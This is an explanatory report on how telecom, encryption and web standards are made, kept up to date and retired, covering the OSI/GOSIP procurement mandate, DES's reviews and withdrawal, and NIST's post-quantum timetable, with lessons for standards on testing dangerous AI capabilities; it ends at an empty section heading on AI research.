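# How telecom, encryption and web standards went out of date, and what standards for testing dangerous AI capabilities can learn

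## How technical standards are made and how they go out of date

A technical standard is a published, agreed specification or procedure, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the steps two computers follow to open an encrypted connection. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards let products from competing firms work together and give buyers and regulators a common way to measure performance.

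Under the usual formal definition, a standard is a document established by consensus among the parties and approved by a recognised body. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) reproduces this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a 2004 vocabulary. A note to the definition adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology, and experience". Some lag behind the technology is therefore intended, since a committee writes down what engineers have already tried.

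### Who writes standards

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and its electrical counterpart, IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), work through national standards bodies, which send experts to committees and vote on the standards. ISO alone has more than 24,000 standards, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on what older standards can teach AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets standards for telephone and radio networks. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols of the internet and is far more open, because anyone can post a draft and argue for it on public mailing lists. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership body, maintains the formats of web pages. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology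 (NIST), a federal agency without regulatory powers, writes computing standards for the government's own use. Industry consortia, which are groups of companies with a shared commercial interest, write many of the remaining standards.

Nearly all standards bodies work by consensus. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) define this as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous, so opponents have a right to be heard but no veto. The committee's leaders alone judge whether consensus exists.

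### From draft to published text

A new edition of the Directives came into force on 5 October 2026, and for the first time ISO and IEC share one set of rules. A full International Standard passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed period |
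| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on a revised draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

At their default lengths, the votes and comment rounds take 38 weeks, not counting the time spent writing. The chair may skip the committee stage, and a draft that passes enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication, so the minimum is 20 weeks of voting. The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though one extension of up to 12 months is allowed. A project that uses its extension can take about four and a half years, including the closing steps. Time spent on trials between laboratories does not count towards the limit, so a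 standard for a test method could take longer.

The IETF has no such deadline. Its standards start as Internet-Drafts, which a working group adopts and revises, sometimes dozens of times, before the steering group approves the text and an editor publishes it as a numbered RFC ("Request for Comments"). *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the average time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) found a similar average for 20 randomly chosen RFCs: three years and four months, of which two years and ten months went on work before the organisation-wide review. Faster editing would therefore save little, because most of the time goes into getting engineers to agree. *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024) gives a much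 higher estimate of six to eight years, but the slides don't explain how it was reached, so a little over three years is the safer figure. By Huston's count, about one in five drafts becomes an RFC.

NIST's early experience was similar. Choi reports in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that the agency estimated a new federal computing standard took three years to write in-house and five with an outside standards group. In the first ten years of its standards programme, it published 27 standards, many of them on simple matters such as punch cards and codes for counties.

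W3C puts more weight on practical testing, requiring experience from working implementations as well as approval by its members (W3C, 2023). A text moves from Working Draft to Candidate Recommendation to Recommendation. W3C removed a fourth stage in August 2025 to cut administrative steps (W3C, 2025). Some groups now deliberately stop at the Candidate stage and publish updated snapshots, which W3C's *Considerations on the final maturity stage of group deliverables* treats as legitimate.

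### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. As McQuistin and colleagues note, deployment of an RFC is voluntary, and many RFCs see little use. A standard becomes binding most directly when a law or regulation cites it. Procurement can have nearly the same force, because if a government buys only equipment that conforms, its suppliers must conform. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SR Matrix 2023 v2.1 update* (2023), from the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, gives the example of ISO/IEC 10646, a catalogue of the world's written characters, which some governments in effect mandate through their own computer systems without naming it in any law. Private contracts work the same way on a smaller scale.

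Liability law can give companies a strong reason to follow a standard without requiring them to. An Ohio statute of 2018, which Choi discusses, shields a business from lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's.

When a law cites a standard, a dated reference fixes one edition. Federal regulations in the United States work this way. An agency must state the document's title, date and edition and tell readers that the document is a requirement, according to the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits each approval to the edition that the agency submitted, so later revisions are not covered. An undated reference follows the newest edition, so later revisions apply "without the need to modify the regulation", according to Electropedia's *undated reference* (2013),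 an entry in the IEC's online dictionary.

If a law cites a standard without a date, an unelected committee can change people's legal duties by publishing a new edition. If the law cites a dated edition, the old edition stays compulsory until somebody amends the law, which can take a very long time. Narayanan and colleagues describe a workshop where speakers estimated that a new US workplace safety rule takes 10 to 12 years to go through its seven stages. Updating a single citation should be quicker, but an official with the time and authority still has to start the process.

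### Writing requirements and checking them

A prescriptive requirement names the method, component or number to use, while a performance-based requirement states the result to achieve and leaves the method open. The American green-building standard LEED, one of the workshop's case studies, has both kinds. Its limit on water use is performance-based because the architect can meet it with better taps, a rainwater tank or a device not yet invented. Its demand for bicycle parking is prescriptive, and a building can satisfy it even if no tenant cycles. An inspector can check a prescriptive requirement by looking, which is a large advantage. Checking water use takes months of measurement, with a method that the parties accept.

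Performance-based wording tends to survive changes in technology better because it does not depend on a particular device. Narayanan and colleagues similarly warn that AI standards tied to one system architecture may not stay useful for long. The difficulty is then choosing a good measurement, since a poor one can go out of date just as a named component can.

Checking whether a standard has been met is called conformity assessment, which ISO and IEC define as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A laboratory tests a product, or an auditor inspects the way a company works. A certification body then issues a certificate based on the results, and an accreditation body checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent. A product certificate covers less than most buyers think, because it records only that a particular version of a product met a particular edition of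 a standard when the laboratory tested it.

### Keeping a standard up to date

Versioning means issuing a standard in identified editions, with rules for moving from one to the next. The IETF does this strictly. *HTTP Cookies*, a 2001 history of one web standard, explains that an RFC's text never changes once it is published, and that a newer RFC with a new number supersedes it. A living standard, by contrast, has no final edition, and its editors revise it continuously. The specification of HTML, the language of web pages, is now a living standard.

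A review clause requires a standards body to reconsider a standard by a set date, but the standard stays in force if the body makes no decision. The best-known example is ISO's systematic review, held every five years. CEN, the European standards committee, sets the same interval for purely European standards in its *Review of European Standards*. When a European standard is identical to an ISO one, CEN follows ISO's decision instead of holding its own review, so a single ISO decision to confirm an old standard can keep it in force across Europe.

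ISO will loosen this arrangement on 1 May 2027, when it replaces the systematic review with "stability dates" that each committee sets for its own documents (ISO, 2026). Users can expect a document's text not to change before its stability date. The limit for a first edition is five years, but each later confirmation can add up to 12 years, and the number of confirmations is unlimited. A standard published in 2027 could therefore remain unchanged until 2044 with only one confirmation vote. Committees may start a revision earlier, but they will have to notice the need themselves.

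The quick ways to fix a published standard do not help much when it goes out of date. ISO and IEC allow corrections only for errors and ambiguities, and expressly exclude information that has become outdated since publication. A newer procedure lets a testing laboratory ask for a clarification, with an answer due four weeks after the responsible group accepts the request, but the answer may not change any requirement. Updating outdated content requires a revision or an amendment, which means starting a new project and repeating most of the stages in the table. If a standard will need frequent changes, the committee can ask for a standing maintenance agency or keep the standard as a database.

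Under a sunset clause, a standard, method or certificate lapses at a set date or event unless somebody renews it. ISO and IEC apply one to their Publicly Available Specifications, which a committee can issue to meet an urgent market need after a simple majority approves them in an eight-week ballot. Within six years, the committee must convert the specification into another type of document, or it is withdrawn automatically. The time limit seems sensible, since these specifications have less agreement behind them.

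How well a sunset clause works depends on how much effort renewal takes. Internet-Drafts usually expire after six months, but an author can restart that period by submitting a new version. Huston found one draft that had been in circulation for 22 years and eight months.

### Three ways of ageing

Some standards are obsolete when they are published because the technology or the market changed while the committee was still working. The classic example is the international network standards of the 1980s, which the US government ordered its agencies to adopt by buying products built to them. ISO and IEC rules now tell committees to cancel or convert a project that will finish so late that firms will already have adopted something else.

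Other standards keep a bad practice in use. The text may have been reasonable when the committee wrote it, and the harm comes from how long it stays in use. It persists because companies have built products around it, auditors check for it, and a law may cite the old edition by date. The equipment and software that already depend on a standard are its installed base, and a large one makes every change expensive. Designers often leave the old option available so that old devices still work. This makes a downgrade possible, in which two machines that both support a stronger method fall back to the weaker one because the standard still permits it.

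Even a formal decision to retire a method takes time. Huitema traced an RFC that advised against using two ageing encryption algorithms, triple-DES and RC4, in Kerberos, a widely used login system. The RFC took 18 months to go from first draft to publication, after a similar draft had stalled in another working group. For much of that time, the steering group had not decided whether the new document should formally replace an older one, and nobody was pressing it to decide. Software makers were then removing the algorithms, Huitema adds, "but very slowly".

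A certificate can also go out of date while the standard behind it is still current. The certificate covers the product as it was on the day of the test, but the manufacturer may since have issued an update, or attackers may have learned a technique that the laboratory never tried. Withdrawing the certificate after every update would punish firms for fixing faults, but leaving it in place may mislead buyers. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that US agencies set up processes for re-testing AI systems as they change, for much the same reason.

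A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. A standard for these evaluations could go out of date in all three ways. New models appear every few months, while a standard takes years to make. A law or contract could keep a weak test in use. A developer can also change a model after it has passed.

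## The OSI network standards and the US government's order to buy them

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data, because each company had its own rules for doing so. Two groups of engineers set out to write common rules, or protocols. Researchers paid by ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), produced TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. Committees at ISO and at the CCITT, the ITU's arm for telephone and telegraph standards, produced a rival set called Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI. By the mid-1980s most governments and large computer companies expected OSI to win. In 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy OSI products, but it dropped the requirement less than five years later.

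### Two designs for a network

The OSI and TCP/IP camps began as one group. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts that an international working group under the American researcher Vint Cerf spent three years on a common design and submitted it to the CCITT in 1975. The telephone engineers who dominated the CCITT rejected it as risky and untested. Cerf left for ARPA, where he and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors. Many of the others joined a new ISO committee that the British computer industry had proposed. It held its first full meeting in February 1978.

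Both designs split data into packets but differed in how the network carried them. TCP/IP sends each packet separately, as a datagram. The lower protocol, IP, does not guarantee delivery, so the computers at each end use TCP to spot missing packets and send them again. The telephone companies preferred virtual circuits, in which the network first sets up a path and then sends every packet along it, much as an exchange connects a call. The OSI committees could not agree on one method, so they included both, which made the standards longer and more complicated.

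OSI's best-known part is its reference model, which divides the work of communication into seven layers. Cables belong to layer 1, reliable delivery between computers to layer 4, and applications such as email to layer 7. Separate committees could then work on separate layers, but they needed the model before they could finish the protocols, and ISO did not publish it until 1984. ARPA's engineers instead wrote protocols, ran them and revised them, and TCP/IP was in daily use before ISO published its model. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected.

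### What agencies had to buy

The US government had paid for TCP/IP but backed OSI. In 1985 the National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move gradually to OSI, and the department agreed. This was a reasonable choice at the time. Russell called OSI "the only game in town" for a business with a mixture of computers, and the internet was a research network whose managers barred commercial traffic from its subsidised backbone until 1992.

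Buying OSI was harder than it sounds. The standards left so many choices open that two products could both conform and still be unable to communicate, according to Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*. The government therefore needed a profile, meaning a list of which options to use. An inter-agency group wrote one, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), based on workshops that NIST had hosted four times a year since 1983. NIST issued it as a Federal Information Processing Standard, FIPS 146, and revised it twice:

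| Edition | Published | Compulsory from | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 146 | August 1988 | 15 August 1990 | Email and file transfer over several kinds of network |
| FIPS 146-1 | April 1991 | October 1992, for the additions | Added remote login, office documents and digital telephone lines |
| FIPS 146-2 | May 1995 | Never | Any open, voluntary standards, including the IETF's |

The second edition of NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) required agencies to buy OSI "in addition to any other requirements" and let them go on buying other protocols indefinitely. The rule covered new networks and major upgrades, so an agency adding a few machines to an existing network did not have to convert it. Cerf and Mills wrote their memo partly because many people wrongly believed that the whole government had to switch to OSI in August 1990.

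An agency head could waive the requirement if OSI would harm the agency's mission, or if it would impose a major cost that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. The agency had to explain the decision in writing, send a copy to NIST, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice in the Federal Register. Agencies could more easily avoid the requirement without a waiver, because their own managers decided whether GOSIP applied to a purchase and NIST was not responsible for enforcement.

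An agency with enough money could also comply by buying OSI products and then using TCP/IP instead. This may have been common. In 1994 Tech Monitor cited observers who said that most of the OSI technology bought under the requirement had stayed in its wrapping. The claim is second-hand and without figures, but it is consistent with the continued growth of TCP/IP inside the government.

Agencies had practical reasons to leave the products unused. The first edition had no remote login, which ARPA's network had offered since before TCP/IP, and agencies did not have to buy the OSI version until October 1992. When the requirement took effect in 1990, ISO had not finished its standards for directories, network management and dynamic routing. The 1991 edition based email on the CCITT's 1984 specifications, although the CCITT had issued new ones in 1988. This is a typical result of citing a particular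 edition of another standard. NIST assured buyers in the 1991 edition that everything in it was on sale or close to it. Fourteen months later, NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992) acknowledged that "complete open solutions are not yet available".

NIST chose protocols by where they came from, so TCP/IP could not fill these gaps in the profile on its merits. NIST preferred international standards and drafts that were on their way to becoming standards, and it excluded other protocols from this preferred category "however mature" they were. American national and military standards could be used only until ISO had something to replace them.

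### How the requirement ended

By 1993 the policy was not working. Bradner, a member of the IETF's steering group, explains in the column *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) that the government ordered a review because the use of TCP/IP kept expanding despite GOSIP. At the request of the White House budget office, NIST appointed nine officials from across the government to a Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel.

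The panel reported in May 1994 that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. According to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), the panel recommended that agencies weigh what they needed to connect to, the equipment they had, the cost, the products on the market and each protocol's status as a standard. It also wanted the government to accept IETF standards as equal to those of the official international bodies.

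Milo Medin, a panel member from NASA, explained the panel's reasoning in a March 1994 talk, NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*. The panel wanted to replace a prescriptive requirement with a performance-based one, giving agencies more discretion and holding them accountable for "end effects, not check off items". The draft report drew 81 comments. American organisations favoured it by two to one, foreign ones opposed it by three to one, and most standards organisations objected strongly. Medin thought the battle had effectively ended long before.

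In May 1995 the Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 146-2, which removed the requirement to buy OSI products and named the IETF alongside ISO and the ITU as a source of suitable standards. The draft that Medin circulated for comment in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179* (1994) cited one numbered list of internet standards. The final version, in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), added "or subsequent versions" so that the reference would not go out of date. The government withdrew FIPS 146-2 in November 1998, along with other obsolete standards.

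### Why OSI lost

TCP/IP started earlier than OSI, and people were using it while its designers were still improving it. These advantages helped TCP/IP more than the slowness of OSI's committees did, though slow committees are the usual explanation. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a reply to Russell from an engineer who lived through the events, argues that the head start mattered more than Russell allows. A network becomes more useful as more people join it, so each new TCP/IP user made OSI less attractive to the next buyer. Russell does supply plenty of evidence that OSI's committees were slow. Any interested party could take part, hundreds of engineers did, and they argued even over whether a text should read "will comply" or "should comply". But TCP/IP was not quick either, as nearly nine years passed between Cerf and Kahn's first paper in 1974 and the switch in 1983.

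The shortage of OSI products was a serious problem in 1990 but less so later. By the time the requirement ended, NIST's register of OSI products that had passed conformance tests ran to roughly 80 pages. Agencies could buy conforming equipment but could reach few people with it.

Price mattered too. A company building OSI equipment had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO, one at a time, whereas anyone could read the TCP/IP specifications for free and often get working code as well. Free OSI software also existed, such as the ISODE package, so the price of code cannot be the whole explanation. The larger difference was that TCP/IP came with operating systems people already used, because the government had paid for it. David Clark, the MIT researcher who oversaw the design of TCP/IP for DARPA, explained in a March 1988 interview that the agency had paid for versions on many operating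 systems, including Unix (Pelkey, 2010, *Interview of Dave Clark*).

It is hard to accept Medin's view that the market would bring networks together and "Government fiat" would not, because the switch of January 1983 was itself government fiat. Clark recalled that users were comfortable with the old protocol and that "we had to legislate it". That order succeeded because it applied to one network, the replacement software worked, and anyone who refused lost their connection. The order of 1990 applied to the whole federal government, the software was incomplete, and agencies could keep what they had. The two cases suggest that an order to switch can work when the replacement is ready and people can no longer use the old technology.

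Politics also made OSI's task harder. Its committees had to satisfy rival computer companies, state telephone monopolies and delegates from ten countries, and IBM's representatives were skilled at steering the debate towards IBM's interests. TCP/IP's designers had a single customer, the Defense Department. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a summary of Russell's later book, which argues that OSI was in an important sense the more open of the two projects. That openness had a drawback, because the easiest way to settle a dispute was to put both sides' preferences into the standard.

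### When to write a standard

Clark had his own explanation, which many students know from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks*. In his account, researchers explore a new technology first, and some time later companies invest heavily in products. The standard should be written in the lull between these two waves of activity. A committee that starts during the research will standardise things that nobody yet understands. If it waits until companies have invested, they will ignore its standard because they have already built something else. When investment follows closely behind research, there may be no lull. Clark called this "the apocalypse of the two elephants", because the standard gets crushed between research and investment.

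OSI arguably missed the lull by standardizing the upper layers too early and basic data transport too late. Its designers fixed the upper layers before they had much experience of what applications needed, and NIST's own profile ended up treating the top three layers as one package for each application. Russell puts American revenues from computer communications at $46 million in 1970 and $4.9 billion in 1988, the year NIST published GOSIP. Much of that money went into proprietary systems rather than TCP/IP, but a buyer who had already invested in any working network had little reason to wait for OSI.

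The argument is more useful for explaining failures than for choosing when to set a standard, because nobody can be sure during a lull that it is one. Clark himself could only raise the question in July 1992. In the slides for his talk to the IETF that month, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, Clark (1992) asked when a standard would arrive for ATM, a network technology from the telephone industry, and warned that it might not match what firms were already building.

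### Running code as a test

Clark's talk is better known for describing how the IETF works: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." IETF engineers distrusted designs that nobody had built. The organization's rules also required implementations, though less strictly than the slogan suggests.

RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 rulebook, set three levels of standard. A specification could usually enter the lowest level, Proposed Standard, without any implementation. To reach the next level, Draft Standard, it needed at least two independent implementations, built from different code, that worked with each other. It could keep only the options and features that two such implementations had demonstrated. The highest level, Internet Standard, also required significant practical use. Having to remove undemonstrated options would have been awkward for OSI,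 whose committees kept options to avoid disputes.

RFC 6410 merged the upper two levels of the IETF's standards track in 2011. An Internet Standard now needed two independent, interoperating implementations, widespread deployment and successful use, and it could not contain unused features that made it much more complex. RFC 6410 also abolished the yearly review of specifications stuck at the lower levels, because the reviews had not taken place. In *Ken Olsen's impact on the Internet*, a discussion among internet veterans, one participant called the demand for several working implementations unique to the IETF, though W3C now has a similar rule. Most IETF specifications never advance beyond Proposed Standard, so much of the internet depends on specifications that never formally had to meet these requirements.

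Working code is also a poor guide to future problems. TCP/IP's designers did not foresee how many addresses the internet would need. In 1992 the internet's architecture board favoured replacing IP with CLNP, OSI's datagram protocol, and the engineers revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, disagrees. He thought CLNP had a reasonable chance, and that the board caused the revolt by choosing it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. The IETF instead designed IPv6, which still carried only about 1% of internet traffic in 2013.

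### What survived of OSI

OSI's veterans have some reason to feel that they have been judged too harshly. Several complained to Russell about an earlier article, and *History of OSI* (Caffarena, 2017) describes his 2013 account as an attempt to make up for it. In the 2013 account, Russell credits OSI with drawing attention to difficult technical questions and training a generation of network engineers. OSI's seven-layer model is still commonly used to teach networking, even though the internet does not follow it.

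Some of the technology survived as well, mostly where engineers could separate it from the rest of OSI. X.509, which the CCITT published in 1988 as part of its directory standards, defines the certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity. LDAP, which many organisations use to look up staff accounts, began as a lightweight way to reach OSI directories over TCP/IP. IS-IS, an OSI protocol for finding routes through a network, needed only modest changes to handle internet traffic, and large internet providers still run it. The IETF heard a presentation on using it for internet traffic in February 1990, six months before GOSIP became compulsory.

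## The DES encryption standard and the setting of retirement dates

GOSIP failed because few agencies wanted the products it required them to buy. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), published earlier in the same federal series, had the opposite problem. Banks and agencies came to depend on it, and it stayed in force for 28 years, including almost eight years after volunteers first broke a DES key in public.

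The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), as NIST was then called, issued DES as FIPS 46 on 15 January 1977 to protect sensitive but unclassified federal data. IBM designed it, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks. It splits each block in half and runs sixteen rounds, each of which mixes one half with part of the key, passes the result through fixed substitution tables and combines it with the other half. Anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards to recover the data. The key is 56 bits long, although an earlier IBM cipher had used 128.

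### Fifty-six bits against faster computers

An attacker who can guess part of a message can try keys one at a time until the decrypted text makes sense. Even well-designed rounds cannot prevent this. The only protection is the number of keys, which for DES is 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion. On average the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, demonstrated a machine that tested about 90 billion keys per second and had cost less than $250,000 to build. At that rate, trying all 72 quadrillion keys would take a little over nine days, and finding the right one would take about 4.6 days on average. The machine won a public contest in 56 hours because it happened to find the key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

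For a key of *k* bits and a search rate of *r* keys per second, the average time to find the key is 2^(*k*−1) / *r* seconds. Each extra bit doubles that time, so if computers double in speed every 18 months, it adds 18 months to the key's useful life. At that pace, a machine costing as much as the EFF's would have needed about 200 years to find a DES key in 1977 and less than two minutes by 2016. A 128-bit key, which has 72 more bits than a DES key, would last 108 years longer. The calculation shows why a fixed key length has a limited life, though the 18-month figure is a rule of thumb and the calculation assumes that nobody finds a mathematical shortcut.

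Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford University, made a similar argument in 1977. They proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys per second, which would try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. NBS thought this estimate was far too low, and later evidence supports NBS. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, circulated a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. If costs halved every 18 months, Wiener's figures imply that Diffie and Hellman's machine would have cost more than $500 million in 1977. But when costs fall this fast, an estimate 28 times too low is wrong by only about seven years, so NBS could have been right about the price and still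 have known roughly when DES would become unsafe.

### Four reviews

A review clause in FIPS 46 required NBS to assess the standard's adequacy within five years. The Federal Register (1999), the US government's official journal, lists the first three reviews in its notice of the fourth.

| Review | What was publicly known about breaking DES | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Diffie and Hellman's $20 million estimate | Reaffirmed |
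| 1987 | The same estimate, with ten more years of faster chips | Reaffirmed, and reissued in 1988 as FIPS 46-1 |
| 1993 | Wiener's $1 million design | Reaffirmed as FIPS 46-2, which also allowed DES in software |
| 1999 | A key found in 56 hours, then another in 22 hours | Reissued as FIPS 46-3, with single DES for older systems only |

DES was reaffirmed mainly because too many people relied on it. It became an American national standard in 1981 and spread through the financial industry. In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing new DES products and offered secret designs instead. Banks objected because they would have had to replace working equipment with devices whose designs they could not inspect. Withdrawing DES in 1987 would have left many organisations with no approved way to protect their data.

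In 1992 NIST asked the public to comment on the costs of several alternatives, including withdrawing the standard. By then researchers had found attacks on DES that needed fewer steps than trying every key, but they required so much matching plain and encrypted text that trying every key was still the practical method. The design had held up well except that its key was too short. The government's own alternative, the Clipper chip of 1993, had a longer key, but few people wanted it. Its algorithm was secret, and officials were to hold copies of every key.

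The 1993 decision is the hardest to defend, because NIST put off work on a replacement. Keeping DES for the moment was reasonable, since most thieves did not have $1 million to spend on one key. But in *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1993), NIST said only that it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, in 1998. The competition that produced a replacement took almost five years. If NIST had started it at the end of 1993, it would have finished at about the time the EFF demonstrated its machine.

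The review clause failed to retire DES because it required NIST only to decide whether the standard was adequate at the time of each review. Reaffirming DES was always easier than withdrawing it. Withdrawal would have imposed a large, visible cost immediately, while the harm from waiting five more years was uncertain and would fall mostly on people who might never learn that someone had read their data. NIST could have used the same reviews to estimate when DES would stop being adequate and to start work on its replacement by then.

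A sunset clause might not have done much better without a replacement ready in time. If DES had lapsed in 1992 with no successor, agencies would have had to choose between renewing it and sending data unprotected, and they would surely have renewed it.

### Choosing a successor in public

In January 1997 NIST announced that it would look for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), five months before volunteers using thousands of ordinary computers over the internet first found a DES key in a public contest. So NIST did not wait for a demonstrated break, though it started late.

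NIST selected AES, the replacement for DES, much more openly than DES was selected in the 1970s. IBM and the NSA had kept the reasons for DES's substitution tables secret, and many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. The tables turned out to protect DES against a form of attack that outsiders did not discover until around 1990, but the secrecy had already reduced trust in the standard. For AES, NIST published the requirements and invited designs from anywhere in the world. It accepted 15 candidates, whose designers spent much of the next two years attacking each other's work, and cut the list to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and explained its reasons in a long report.

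NIST published AES as FIPS 197 in November 2001. It offers keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, so users can move to a longer key without waiting for a new standard. FIPS 197 also has a five-year review clause, but the clause matters much less than it did for DES, because even the shortest AES key leaves a century of margin against faster conventional computers.

In the meantime, NIST relied on triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) specified both single and triple DES but allowed single DES only in older systems. Triple DES was slow, but engineers could build it from parts they already had. The best known attack on it takes about 2^112 steps, so it added 56 bits of protection over single DES, or 84 years by the arithmetic above.

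The government proposed withdrawing single DES as a standard in NIST's *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS)* (2004), and the Secretary of Commerce approved the withdrawal in May 2005. NIST (2005) explained that DES "no longer provides the security that is needed", which the EFF had demonstrated nearly seven years earlier. Under NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005), agencies had until May 2007 to stop using products that NIST had already certified with DES under FIPS 140, its standard for encryption equipment.

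### Announcing the end in advance

NIST has since adopted a different method. Special Publication 800-131A, which it first issued in 2011, gives each algorithm and key length a grade, often with the date on which the grade will change:

| Grade | What an agency may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use it, with no known security risk if the agency follows NIST's guidance |
| Deprecated | Use it, but accept some security risk |
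| Disallowed | Not use it to protect anything new |
| Legacy use | Use it only to read or check data that someone protected earlier |

The "deprecated" grade serves as a warning to buyers: equipment that uses the algorithm still complies, but buying more of it looks unwise. Legacy use allows agencies to keep using an algorithm on old data, which a simple ban would prevent. An agency may need to decrypt a file or check a signature many years after the algorithm has become unsafe for new work.

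Triple DES went through all these grades. In 2016 researchers showed that its small 64-bit blocks, inherited from DES, could leak information when one key encrypted a large amount of web traffic. Its 112 bits of protection against key searches did not protect against this attack. In 2019 NIST deprecated triple DES and announced that it would disallow the cipher for new encryption after 31 December 2023, which it did. Agencies may still use it to decrypt old data.

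A retirement date can still come very late, as with SHA-1. This hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it is secure only if nobody can produce two files with the same fingerprint. Chinese researchers found a theoretical way to do this in 2005, and a team from Google and a Dutch research institute produced two such files in 2017. NIST had disallowed SHA-1 for most new digital signatures after 2013, but other uses remained. In December 2022 it told agencies to stop using SHA-1 altogether by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first serious attack. NIST says it gave long notice because manufacturers need time to redesign and recertify their products.

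Retirement dates can also slip. NIST originally planned to end the use of keys with about 80 bits of strength, including 1024-bit RSA keys, by the end of 2010. In the first edition of SP 800-131A, it instead deprecated them for three more years and disallowed them for new signatures only after 2013. This delay was modest compared with that of DES, and suppliers knew the new date when they planned their products. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, a draft revision of SP 800-131A from October 2024 would raise the minimum strength from 112 bits to 128.

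### The post-quantum timetable

The largest retirement so far concerns public-key cryptography, the methods that let strangers agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures. The main ones are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), which relies on a related problem. A sufficiently large quantum computer would solve both quickly. Longer keys would help little, so NIST has to retire entire families of algorithms.

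Nobody has built such a computer, but waiting for one before switching to new algorithms would be a mistake, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. If data must stay secret for 15 years and the switch takes 10, the switch has to begin at least 25 years before the computer arrives.

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and a draft timetable that November. The final version appeared on 27 October 2026 as NIST IR 8547, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Other US authorities have set their own deadlines:

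| Date | What changes | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New equipment for national security systems must support post-quantum algorithms | NSA |
| 31 December 2030 | The most important federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys | Executive Order 14412 |
| After 2030 | RSA and ECC become deprecated | NIST |
| 31 December 2031 | The most important federal systems must use post-quantum signatures | Executive Order 14412 |
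| After 2035 | RSA and ECC become disallowed | NIST |

The final timetable is stricter than the draft. In the draft's table of signature algorithms, as reproduced by NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, only the weaker keys became deprecated after 2030, while keys with at least 128 bits of strength kept full approval until 2035. The final version deprecates all approved key sizes after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. The executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 covers key agreement before signatures, presumably because recorded traffic is already at risk, whereas a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

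Not everyone is likely to meet these dates. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports NIST's estimate that the new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years to spread through existing technology. Counted from August 2024, that is between 2034 and 2044, mostly after the deadline. The article also cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and found that none of the 24 agencies it examined had fully carried out three basic preparations. NIST itself concedes that the deadlines "leave little margin", according to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026). Still, now that the dates are known, auditors can measure how far behind a late agency is.

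### How AI research affected the dates

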